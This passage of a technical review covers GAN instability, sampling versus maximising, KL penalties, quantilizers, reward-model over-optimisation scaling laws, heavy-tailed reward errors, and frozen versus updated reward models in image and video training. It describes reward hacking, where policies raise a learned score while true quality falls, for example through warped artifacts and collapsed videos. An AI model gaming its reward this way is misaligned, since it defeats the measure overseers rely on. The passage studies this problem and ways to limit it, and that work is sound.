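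DAT lowered the FID of SNGAN, a GAN that already limits its discriminator's Lipschitz constant, from 19.75 to 17.93 on CIFAR-10. Perturbing only the real images gave an FID of 19.48, and perturbing only the generated images gave 19.64, so most of the gain required perturbing both. On bedroom images, DAT lowered the FID of another GAN, SSGAN, from 23.54 to 20.43.

These gains do not prove that adversarial noise in the gradient caused the instability. Liu and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Repeating the discriminator's update on unperturbed images gave results like the ordinary GAN's, and replacing the adversarial perturbation with random noise made the FID slightly worse. But their analysis also shows that, for small perturbations, AS-GAN is approximately equivalent to training with a zero-centred gradient penalty on real images. Such a penalty stabilises even the Dirac-GAN,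 which has no adversarial noise. The random-noise test cannot show whether AS-GAN helps by removing adversarial noise or by penalising the discriminator's gradient, because random perturbations mostly cancel out and so barely penalise that gradient.

Li and colleagues derive a similar equivalence for DAT. It acts as a zero-centred penalty when the discriminator is right about an image, which is the usual case, and rewards a steeper slope when it is wrong. They also compared several methods on CIFAR-10, again by FID:

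| GAN objective | No penalty | Penalty towards a slope of 1 | Zero-centred penalty | AS-GAN | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.20 | 27.80 | 29.76 | 27.24 | 26.98 |
| Least squares | 25.20 | 24.40 | 28.67 | 26.46 | 24.38 |
| Wasserstein | 29.43 | 26.03 | 43.06 | 25.98 | 25.67 |

DAT did much better than the zero-centred penalty, so the two are not interchangeable in practice. But it beat the penalty that pushes the slope towards 1, which uses no adversarial examples, by only 0.82, 0.02 and 0.36. The least-squares GAN did worse with AS-GAN than with no penalty. A convincing test would have to remove the misleading patterns from the gradient without making the discriminator flatter, and DAT and AS-GAN do both.

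### Memorisation and collapse in BigGAN

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, found that some settings that were stable in small GANs failed in large ones. Their BigGAN models trained on up to 2,048 images per step, eight times as many as the model they started from. With up to 1,024 images per step, training stayed stable for a million steps. With 2,048, it collapsed after 732,000 steps, or after about 295,000 if the networks were also wider. The images kept improving until the collapse, so they used copies of the networks saved before it.

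Brock and colleagues looked for a cause in each network. In some of the generator's layers, the largest singular value, which measures how strongly a layer can amplify its input, grew throughout training and exploded when training collapsed. Capping it did not prevent the collapse. An R1 penalty on the discriminator did prevent collapse, but at its default strength it reduced the Inception Score by 45%. Even the weakest setting that prevented sudden collapse reduced the score by 20%. They concluded that the instability comes from the interaction of the two networks, and accepted collapse in exchange for better images.

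"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" reports that the discriminator was memorising its training data. It was right about more than 98% of the ImageNet photographs it had trained on, but only 50–55% of photographs it had not seen, which is no better than guessing. A new image might therefore not get a high score, even if it was perfectly realistic.

This memorisation is a serious flaw in the discriminator, but the evidence does not show that the generator exploited it or that it caused the collapse. It appeared whichever regulariser Brock and colleagues used, and strong regularisers prevented collapse, so memorisation alone is probably not enough to cause it. For most of the training, the discriminator's loss approached zero, which means it was telling real examples from generated ones with few errors. At the collapse, the loss jumped. The generator may have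 suddenly found outputs that the discriminator classified as real, but a breakdown of the discriminator would produce the same jump.

### Stable GANs since 2025

These failures gave GANs a reputation for being hard to train, which Huang and colleagues set out to correct in 2025. Their model, R3GAN, combines both gradient penalties, R1 and R2, with the loss that compares each generated image with a real one. On the stacked digits, training with R1 alone diverged early under both the classic loss and the new one, and changing the strength of the penalty did not help with the new loss. Each time, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Adding R2 made training stable under both losses.

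This problem does not appear in the Dirac-GAN, because its discriminator is a straight line with the same slope everywhere, which makes the two penalties identical. In practice, a discriminator can be flat around the real images and very steep around the generated ones. Early in training, the two sets are far apart, so flattening the discriminator around one does little to flatten it around the other. The convergence proof for R1 avoids this difficulty by assuming that training starts near the solution.

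Stable training let Huang and colleagues discard the many tricks in StyleGAN2 and use newer network designs. Removing the tricks raised the FID on photographs of faces from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and the newer networks then lowered it to 7.05. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 in a single pass, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model that uses 79 passes. R3GAN's images were somewhat less varied than those of many diffusion models, and Huang and colleagues had not tested it on larger ImageNet pictures or on text prompts.

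Adversarial training has also returned as a way to speed up diffusion models, which normally build a picture over many steps. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, converted a model with 8 billion weights so that it produces an image or a two-second video at 1280 by 720 pixels in one step. The discriminator was equally large. Training the original model adversarially led straight to collapse, so they took several precautions:

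- They first trained the generator to imitate the diffusion model in one step, which gave blurry but usable pictures.
- They built the discriminator from the same pretrained diffusion model.
- They approximated R1 by penalising any difference between the discriminator's outputs for a real sample and for a slightly noisy copy of it. The exact penalty needs second derivatives, which the software for training such large networks did not support.

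Without the approximate penalty, the discriminator's loss soon reached zero and the generator produced plain coloured plates. These outputs were as unrealistic as any fooling input, but the discriminator recognised them as generated with near certainty. Even with the penalty, Lin and colleagues stopped image training after 350 generator updates, before quality began to fall.

Human raters compared the one-step images with those the original model made in 25 steps. Lin and colleagues scored each quality as the share of comparisons the one-step model won minus the share it lost. The one-step model scored +37.2% for visual fidelity (detail and realism), but −13.1% for the structure of objects and bodies and −8.1% for agreement with the prompt. One-step video scored +10.4% for fidelity and −38.5% for structure. Lin and colleagues suspect that a one-step generator has too little capacity to switch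 sharply between different kinds of picture.

In *Adversarial Flow Models*, a later paper with the same lead author, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) identify another cause of instability, unrelated to flaws in the discriminator. The GAN objective does not determine which z should produce which image. If z and the real data both follow the same bell curve centred on 0, then G(z) = z and G(z) = −z are both perfect generators. With images there are infinitely many solutions, and the generator keeps drifting among them during training. When they trained a standard transformer as a GAN, it diverged.

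Their remedy adds a penalty on the squared distance between z and G(z), which favours the solution that moves each input least. A strong penalty would make the generator copy z, so they reduce it over the course of training. They also use approximate versions of R1 and R2. In a one-dimensional test, the method learned the same mapping from every random start, while ordinary GANs learned different ones. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, it reached an FID of 2.38 in one step, and 1.94 with a 112-layer network. W-Flow, introduced in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), has since lowered the one-step record to 1.29.

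Adversarial training can also improve generators that still take many steps. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a discriminator to refine two already trained models, SiT and JiT. Without guidance, a common technique for sharpening samples, SiT's FID fell from 8.26 to 3.63 and JiT's from 7.17 to 3.57. With guidance, the gains were smaller. SiT went from 2.06 to 1.53, while JiT, which started at 1.86, only reached 1.80. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several recent video methods that use adversarial losses to cut generation to one or a few steps, including one fast enough for live streaming.

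Researchers still have to work to keep joint training stable. *FAIL* (2026), a paper on training image generators to imitate good examples, calls adversarial training "notoriously unstable". Its method trains a pretrained discriminator further before updating the generator.

### Whether instability is evidence of exploitation

The instability of GANs is, on its own, weak evidence that optimisers exploit discriminators. If exploitation were the main cause, a more accurate discriminator should make training steadier, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator approached perfection. Even a flawless discriminator would not stop a generator from drifting among equally good solutions. The Dirac-GAN also cycles, although its discriminator's only weakness is that it lags slightly behind the generator.

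The argument is partly right. Invisible changes to an image do change an ordinary discriminator's output, and the generator learns from the same gradient that reveals those changes. That probably contributes to poor training, although the gains from AS-GAN and DAT do not show how much. The experiments that froze the discriminator of a finished GAN are much better evidence, because the score kept improving while the images deteriorated. Co-training limits this damage by correcting the score as the generator changes, and the cycling is a side effect of the delay in that correction.

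*AdvFD* (2026) shows both sides of this trade-off. It trains a one-step generator to lower a Fréchet distance, the kind of measure behind FID. When the network that computes the image features is fixed, the generator can leave differences that those features miss. Training the features adversarially exposed such differences and improved the results, even as measured by other networks that weren't used in training. But the adversarial features made training unstable until the researchers whitened them, which means rescaling them to be uncorrelated and vary equally.

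## Sampling, conditioning and maximising

GANs make lifelike faces, while a search for the highest-scoring face usually produces something strange. These results are compatible because a generator and a search perform different tasks. A request for "a good face" could mean any of four things, and part of the dispute over Grace's argument is about which of them an AI planner resembles.

A simple example shows the difference. Suppose each "face" is a single number x drawn from the normal distribution N(0,1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its score is x itself.

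| Request | Name | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a typical face | Sampling | A number, usually between −2 and 2 |
| Find the most probable face | Finding the mode | 0 |
| Draw from the faces that score well | Conditioning | For the top 10% of scores, a number above 1.28, on average 1.75 |
| Find the input with the highest face score | Maximising | None, because x can grow without limit |

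Sampling and finding the mode use only the distribution of faces, and maximising uses only the score. Conditioning uses both.

The mode looks like an ordinary sample when each sample is a single number, but not when it is many numbers. If you draw 512 numbers from N(0,1) and treat them as the coordinates of a point, the point almost always lies between 20 and 25 units from the origin. The most probable point is the origin, but samples almost never fall near it.

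### The average input and the most probable image

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a GAN that starts from 512 random numbers, z. A small network turns z into another 512 numbers, w, and the rest of the generator builds a picture from w. Averaging w over many random draws of z gives a central point. According to *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022), a StyleGAN trained on faces turns this point into a "typical", high-fidelity face.

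The ordinary face at StyleGAN's centre is not necessarily the most probable face, because the most probable input need not give the most probable output. For example, a generator might turn a number z from N(0,1) into e^z. The most probable input, 0, gives 1, but the outputs are densest at about 0.37, because the generator packs them more tightly there. The face at the centre shows that StyleGAN handles central inputs well, but not which face is most probable. It is even weaker evidence about the input with the highest score, since no score is involved.

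Users of StyleGAN exploit the centre with the truncation trick, which moves each w part of the way towards the average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0 every input gives the same face. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) reports that truncation removed nearly all visible artifacts, such as flower-like patches on heads, but reduced variety. Karras and colleagues used ψ = 0.7 for their sheet of sample faces and turned truncation off when they measured FID. Truncation works less well on varied data. In a StyleGAN trained on art, moving towards the overall average gradually lost the requested subject, such as flowers, so *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* uses the average for that subject instead.

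For diffusion models, researchers have looked for the most probable images directly. In normal use, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps towards more probable images, usually adding a little fresh noise each time. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, took partly denoised images and completed them without the fresh noise. This approximate method almost always gave images of higher probability than normal sampling did, and they looked wrong:

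- Starting from high noise, the results were blank images.
- From moderate noise, they resembled cartoon drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons.
- From low noise, they were blurry.

Normal sampling never returns such images in practice. Blurring a picture also raised its probability, and on a set of face photographs the model's probability estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. A plain image has high density because it lacks the fine detail that makes each photograph unusual. But there are far more detailed images than plain ones, so nearly every sample is detailed.

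The most probable text is odd for a similar reason. Each word multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. If a language model gives each word of a hundred-word reply a probability of about 0.2, the whole reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. An empty reply is far more probable even if its chance is one in a million, though hardly any user would see it. Comparing the average probability per word removes the advantage of short texts but favours repetition, because a phrase that has already occurred several times becomes easy to predict. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that the most likely output is often poor, and that methods using the whole distribution can do substantially better, for example in translation.

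### Classifier guidance

Sampling gives a realistic image but no control over its subject. Classifier guidance adds control by combining a diffusion model with a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the probability of an image x given a label y is

log p(x | y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The last term does not depend on the image, so the direction that makes x a more probable "face" is the diffusion model's own direction plus the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for "face". The classifier must work on noisy images because it guides the picture from the start. Many current models use no classifier and instead compare the network's predictions with and without the caption.

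Users often multiply the classifier's term by a strength w. With perfect networks, w = 1 gives exact conditioning. Larger values give samples from a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)^w, but only approximately, because of the steps through noisy images. The learned prior p(x) keeps the image near the data, while the classifier pushes it towards a high score.

The prior can strongly limit how far guidance moves the output. In the earlier example with two classes centred on +1 and −1, a search by score alone never stops. With the prior, the distribution guided towards class A peaks at 1 when w = 1, at about 1.65 when w = 10 and at about 2.45 when w = 100, which is still a plausible value for a member of class A.

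Much of this restraint comes from the choice of score. The log-probability of a class can never exceed 0, so it levels off as the classifier becomes confident and then has little further effect on the outputs. The log-odds, 2x, keep rising. With the same prior, using them as the guide at a strength of 10 would centre the outputs on 21, far from any real example.

### Maximising a score with a KL penalty

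Language-model training uses a similar compromise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a network called the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which replies they would prefer. Training then adjusts the language model, often called the policy, to raise the reward model's score. Korbak and colleagues point out that, like a generator trained against a frozen discriminator, a policy trained on this score alone does best by producing only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

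The usual remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence from the original policy. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, then

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

where E_q is an average over outputs of the new policy. If q makes everything it produces ten times as probable as p did, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The training objective becomes

J(q) = E_q[s(x)] − β · KL(q‖p)

where s is the score and β sets how much a departure from p costs. The best q has an exact formula:

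p*(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/β) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the short proof:

1. Rearrange the formula for p* to get s(x) = β log(p*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z.
2. Substitute this into J. The terms containing p cancel, leaving J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖p*).
3. The first term does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative. J is therefore highest when KL(q‖p*) is zero, which happens only when q equals p*.

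Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with p as the prior and exp(s(x)/β) as the evidence. This soft form of conditioning makes high-scoring outputs more probable without discarding the rest. Sampling from p* approaches plain sampling from p as β grows, and approaches maximising the score as β approaches zero. Classifier guidance is intended to sample from a distribution of the same form, with log p(y | x) as the score and β = 1/w.

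In the bell-curve example, p = N(0,1) and s(x) = x, so p* is proportional to exp(−x²/2 + x/β). Completing the square gives N(1/β, 1), the original curve shifted right by 1/β. Its KL divergence from the original is 1/(2β²).

Now suppose the score is wrong above 3. The true value equals x up to 3 but 6 − x beyond that, where it falls as the score rises. Only about one draw in 740 from the original distribution exceeds 3, and the score overestimates the true value by less than 0.001 on average. A test on ordinary samples would probably miss the error.

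| β | Distribution of outputs | KL (nats) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | N(0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | N(1,1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | N(2,1) | 2 | 2 | 1.83 |
| 1/3 | N(3,1) | 4.5 | 3 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | N(5,1) | 12.5 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | N(10,1) | 50 | 10 | −4.00 |

With β = 1, the score is nearly accurate, because only 2.3% of outputs lie beyond 3. With β = 0.2, 97.7% do, and the average score is five times as high as with β = 1, but the true value is no better. At β = 0.1, the outputs are much worse than the policy's outputs before any training. The penalty works as intended in every row, and the outputs stay equally varied throughout. But the penalty contains no information about where the score is wrong, so someone has to choose β, and the score doesn't show when β is too small.

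### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling reaches high scores without any training, by drawing n outputs from the original model and keeping the one that scores highest. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. In the bell-curve example, the best of 1,000 draws averages about 3.2, just past the point where the true value starts to fall. Matching the average score of 5 that β = 0.2 gives would take about two million draws.

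A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best output found. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 paper for AI systems that choose actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, suggested in its announcement *New paper* (2015) using actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. An action that people almost never take then remains unlikely, however high its score.

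A quantilizer discards the lower-scoring actions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as under the trusted distribution. For any harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The limit is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This guarantee doesn't require knowing what the harm is or which actions cause it.

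In the bell-curve example, the harm is the amount by which the score overestimates the true value, which averages about 0.00076 under N(0,1). A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average score of 2.67 and an average overestimate of 0.076, exactly a hundred times as much. Its average true value, 2.59, is higher than any in the table above. *Another view of quantilizers* derives quantilizing as the cautious choice in this kind of situation, where a score is accurate on average over a base distribution but may be wrong in the worst possible places.

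Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than n times as probable. A KL penalty sets no such limit, because exp(s(x)/β) can be arbitrarily large for a single output.

A quantilizer's guarantee limits its performance. An average score of 5 in the example would require q to be less than one in a million, and a limit of over a million times the original harm offers little protection. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the factors multiply, so two independent choices with q = 0.1 can make a harmful pair of actions 100 times as probable. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, since the trusted distribution may then already carry a large expected harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.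 Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the quantilizer fails, perhaps suddenly.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as an optimiser pushes a language model towards a learned score. Asking people to rate enough replies would have been too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for them. The experiment ran as follows:

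1. A language model based on GPT-3 wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts.
2. The large "gold" model marked the better reply in each pair, for 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, learned from these labels.
4. Gao and colleagues optimised replies against a frozen proxy, with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

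The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. They called this over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

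Larger proxy reward models were safer to optimise against, because b fell smoothly as they grew, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but it didn't over-optimise more than the smaller policy, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

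The decline helps identify what is wrong with the proxy. If the proxy score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score would partly select for noise. If the true value and the noise had equal variances, each extra point of score would bring half a point of true value on average, so the average true value would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures on replies unlike its training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

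In these experiments, a KL penalty let reinforcement learning reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

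The gold model and the proxies were all neural networks built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that people would notice. The study also left out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. For both reasons, real over-optimisation could be worse than the curves show.

The same problem occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's comparisons without first building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

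### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of its errors, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

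Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score while staying as close as desired to the original policy in KL divergence. It does so by producing outputs with huge errors slightly more often. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and a policy raises that chance to 10/t. For large t, this adds about 15 to the average score. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats when t is 1,000 and only about 0.0003 nats when t is a million. If the original chance were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be nearly 10 nats at t = 1,000 and would not shrink as t grew.

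Such a policy is almost identical to the original, so its true value hardly changes. The formula for p* also fails, because the average of exp(s(x)/β) under the original policy is infinite for every β, so Z does not exist. A real language model has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum, but they can still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters.

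Sampling only from high scores does not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that if heavy-tailed errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the score threshold eventually returns the average true value to what it was without selection, because very high scores then reflect only large errors. A quantilizer would still limit the harm, but at a very small q it would gain almost nothing.

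With light-tailed, independent errors, the opposite happens, and weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without bound if it has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models. The scores Starling 7B-alpha gave to text from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised a policy's average reward by only about 0.02, but its KL divergence by over 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it cannot rule out larger errors.

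Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true value are not independent. In the bell-curve example, the error has a light tail but occurs only where the true value has begun to fall, and a small β ruins the result. Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which errors average zero at every true value but are large when the true value is middling and absent when it is very high or very low. Selecting for extreme scores then selects outputs of middling true value. A weak penalty can therefore be unsafe even when the reward model's errors have light tails and average zero.

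Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would remove its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### How much optimisation the training data supports

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, each reply has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ, and the optimiser learns about these values only from M comparisons. If the policy may move K nats from the original, its average gain in true value is at most

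σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2fM)))

where f is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), holds even if the optimiser knows every true value. The bell-curve example meets it exactly while the score is accurate, with a gain of 1/β at a KL of 1/(2β²). The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the highest of that many random values grows very slowly with M. Optimising beyond about log(fM) nats therefore brings little more true value and risks over-optimisation.

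Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons used to train a proxy, with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each one reached. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while M itself explained 57.1%. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

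The exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness, because log M did almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%) and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about replies outside it, but the experiment tested the proxies on new prompts, which required them to generalise. The largest best-of-n search, over 8,192 replies, reached only about 8 nats, less than the 10 nats Gao and colleagues tested in 2022.

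## Frozen and co-trained reward models compared

Gao and colleagues froze each proxy reward model before optimising replies against it, as developers usually do when they train language models on human feedback. A frozen reward model plays the same role as the frozen discriminator in the GAN experiments. Since 2025, several groups have instead kept updating the reward model as the policy changed, as GANs do with the discriminator. Their experiments cover images, video, text and music, but not all include a frozen reward model for comparison.

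### How a reward model becomes a discriminator

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the policy as a GAN's generator, the reward model as its discriminator, and the reward as the discriminator's score.

The score reaches the trained model in different ways, however. A GAN's generator receives the discriminator's gradient through every pixel. A language model picks one word at a time, and no gradient passes back through that choice, so training has to rely on the score alone. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

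1. The policy produces several outputs for the same prompt.
2. The reward model scores each of them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes outputs with a positive result more likely and outputs with a negative result less likely.

Developers now use GRPO for pictures, video and sound as well. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on this since mid-2025. They also warn that visual reward models are especially prone to reward hacking, where training raises the score but doesn't improve, or even damages, what the score was meant to measure.

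Reward models usually turn people's choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers output a to output b is

1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where r is the score. Training adjusts r to make the observed choices probable. If the preferred output always comes from a trusted source and the other always comes from the policy, the same training produces a discriminator. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score for an output y to a prompt x is then

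r*(x, y) = log(τ(y | x) / q(y | x)) + c(x)

where τ is the distribution of the trusted source and q is the distribution of the outputs that training compares with it. The term c(x) is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels in GRPO. What remains is the logarithm of a density ratio, the same quantity that an optimal GAN discriminator estimates.

One of their examples has two kinds of answer. The trusted source gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the policy does the reverse. The table extends the example to other policies.

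| How often the policy gives A | Optimal score of A minus that of B |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | −1.56 |

With the score frozen at the first row, A always earns 2.77 more than B, so the policy scores highest by never giving B. If the researchers keep refitting the score, A's advantage shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the source, and turns negative if the policy gives A more often than the source does.

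A reward model trained on people's preferences doesn't go out of date in quite this way, because a good answer stays good however often the policy gives it. But the policy can produce outputs unlike any that people judged, and the reward model may score these inaccurately. Updating might help with either problem if the new training data cover what the policy now produces.

### Artifacts under frozen image rewards

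Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open model that makes pictures from text, against frozen rewards for up to about 3,000 steps. They used three rewards separately, and also combined the first two:

- HPS, a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between pictures
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects in the prompt
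- ORM, a model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt

The HPS reward produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and other quality measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. The Grounding DINO and ORM rewards produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Under all four settings, many pictures also contained structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

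To find out why the rewards allowed such errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one clean and one with visible artifacts. They then checked which picture each reward model scored higher.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
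| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did barely better than chance, and the detector and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score. A policy could therefore produce a third arm and lose little or no reward. This is a milder failure than a fooling input, because the reward models barely penalised the errors but did not particularly reward them.

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, in the last row, as a remedy. They give an existing vision-language model a picture and the question of whether it contains unrealistic artifacts, and use the probability of the answer "no" as the score. An automatic procedure refined the question's wording using about 200 labelled pictures. The researchers then added this score to the other rewards.

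GPT-4o graded the realism of the pictures. For the smaller Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, even though the pictures contained artifacts, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.576. For the larger Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, while training on both rewards raised it to 0.661. Not every frozen reward lowered the larger model's realism, since training on ORM alone raised it to 0.580.

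ArtifactReward is itself a frozen reward model, and it gave the flawed picture the higher score in 39 of the 202 pairs. It addresses a weakness people had already noticed, and the experiments do not show whether much longer training would expose another.

### Updating the reward with reference images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, updated the reward model during training. They noticed that existing reward models gave many excellent pictures low scores, so they compared the scores of the policy's pictures with those of eight reference pictures for each prompt. Whenever the policy's pictures scored higher on average, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained part of the reward model, with the references as good examples and the policy's pictures as bad ones.

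The policy was Stable Diffusion 3, and the reward model was PickScore, another version of CLIP trained on human preferences.

| Training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| None | 21.70 |
| Frozen reward, with a KL penalty | 21.84 |
| Frozen reward | 22.82 |
| Updated reward | 22.78 |

The frozen and updated rewards led to almost the same PickScore, but when twelve expert raters compared the pictures on 100 prompts, those from the updated reward won 70% of the comparisons for image quality. The KL penalty removed most of the gain in PickScore, and Mao and colleagues report that its pictures also looked worse. They found the penalty's strength hard to set, since a strong penalty blocked improvement and a weak one did not prevent reward hacking.

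Updating PickScore did not remove all of its bias. The generator trained with the updated reward beat the original Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics but lost to it on image quality. The update retrained only the last two layers of PickScore's image network, which may have left much of the bias in place.

They also trained the policy to draw legible words. The reward came from text-recognition software, which they could not retrain in the same way, so they added a fixed reward for similarity to a reference picture. The words were as legible as before, with an accuracy of 0.91, and raters preferred the new pictures for aesthetics 85.3% of the time. Since neither reward was updated during training, the improvement must have come from the reference pictures, as most of the improvement did in Montero and Lisani's underwater experiment.

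In a third version, Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with a small trainable classifier on top of DINOv2, a frozen image-recognition network. They updated the classifier ten times for every update of the policy. Raters preferred these pictures to those from a policy trained on a fixed measure of DINO similarity 66.3% of the time for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. This comparison comes close to testing the effect of freezing the reward model, though the two scores also differ in form.

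### CoRe and the collapse of generated video

The fullest comparison is in *CORE*, where Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion weights. Wan2.1 works on a compressed version of the video, called a latent, and decodes it into pictures only at the end. Their reward model scores unfinished, still noisy latents, which avoids the computation of decoding them. They trained it on pairs of videos in which one was preferred to the other, then froze it.

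Optimising against this score alone ruined the generator within minutes. The reward levelled off near 0.95 after about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100.

Su and colleagues then added an anchor, which slowed the damage by also training the generator on its original task of reconstructing real videos from noise. In the table, motion is the percentage of test clips with substantial movement, and image quality is an automatic rating.

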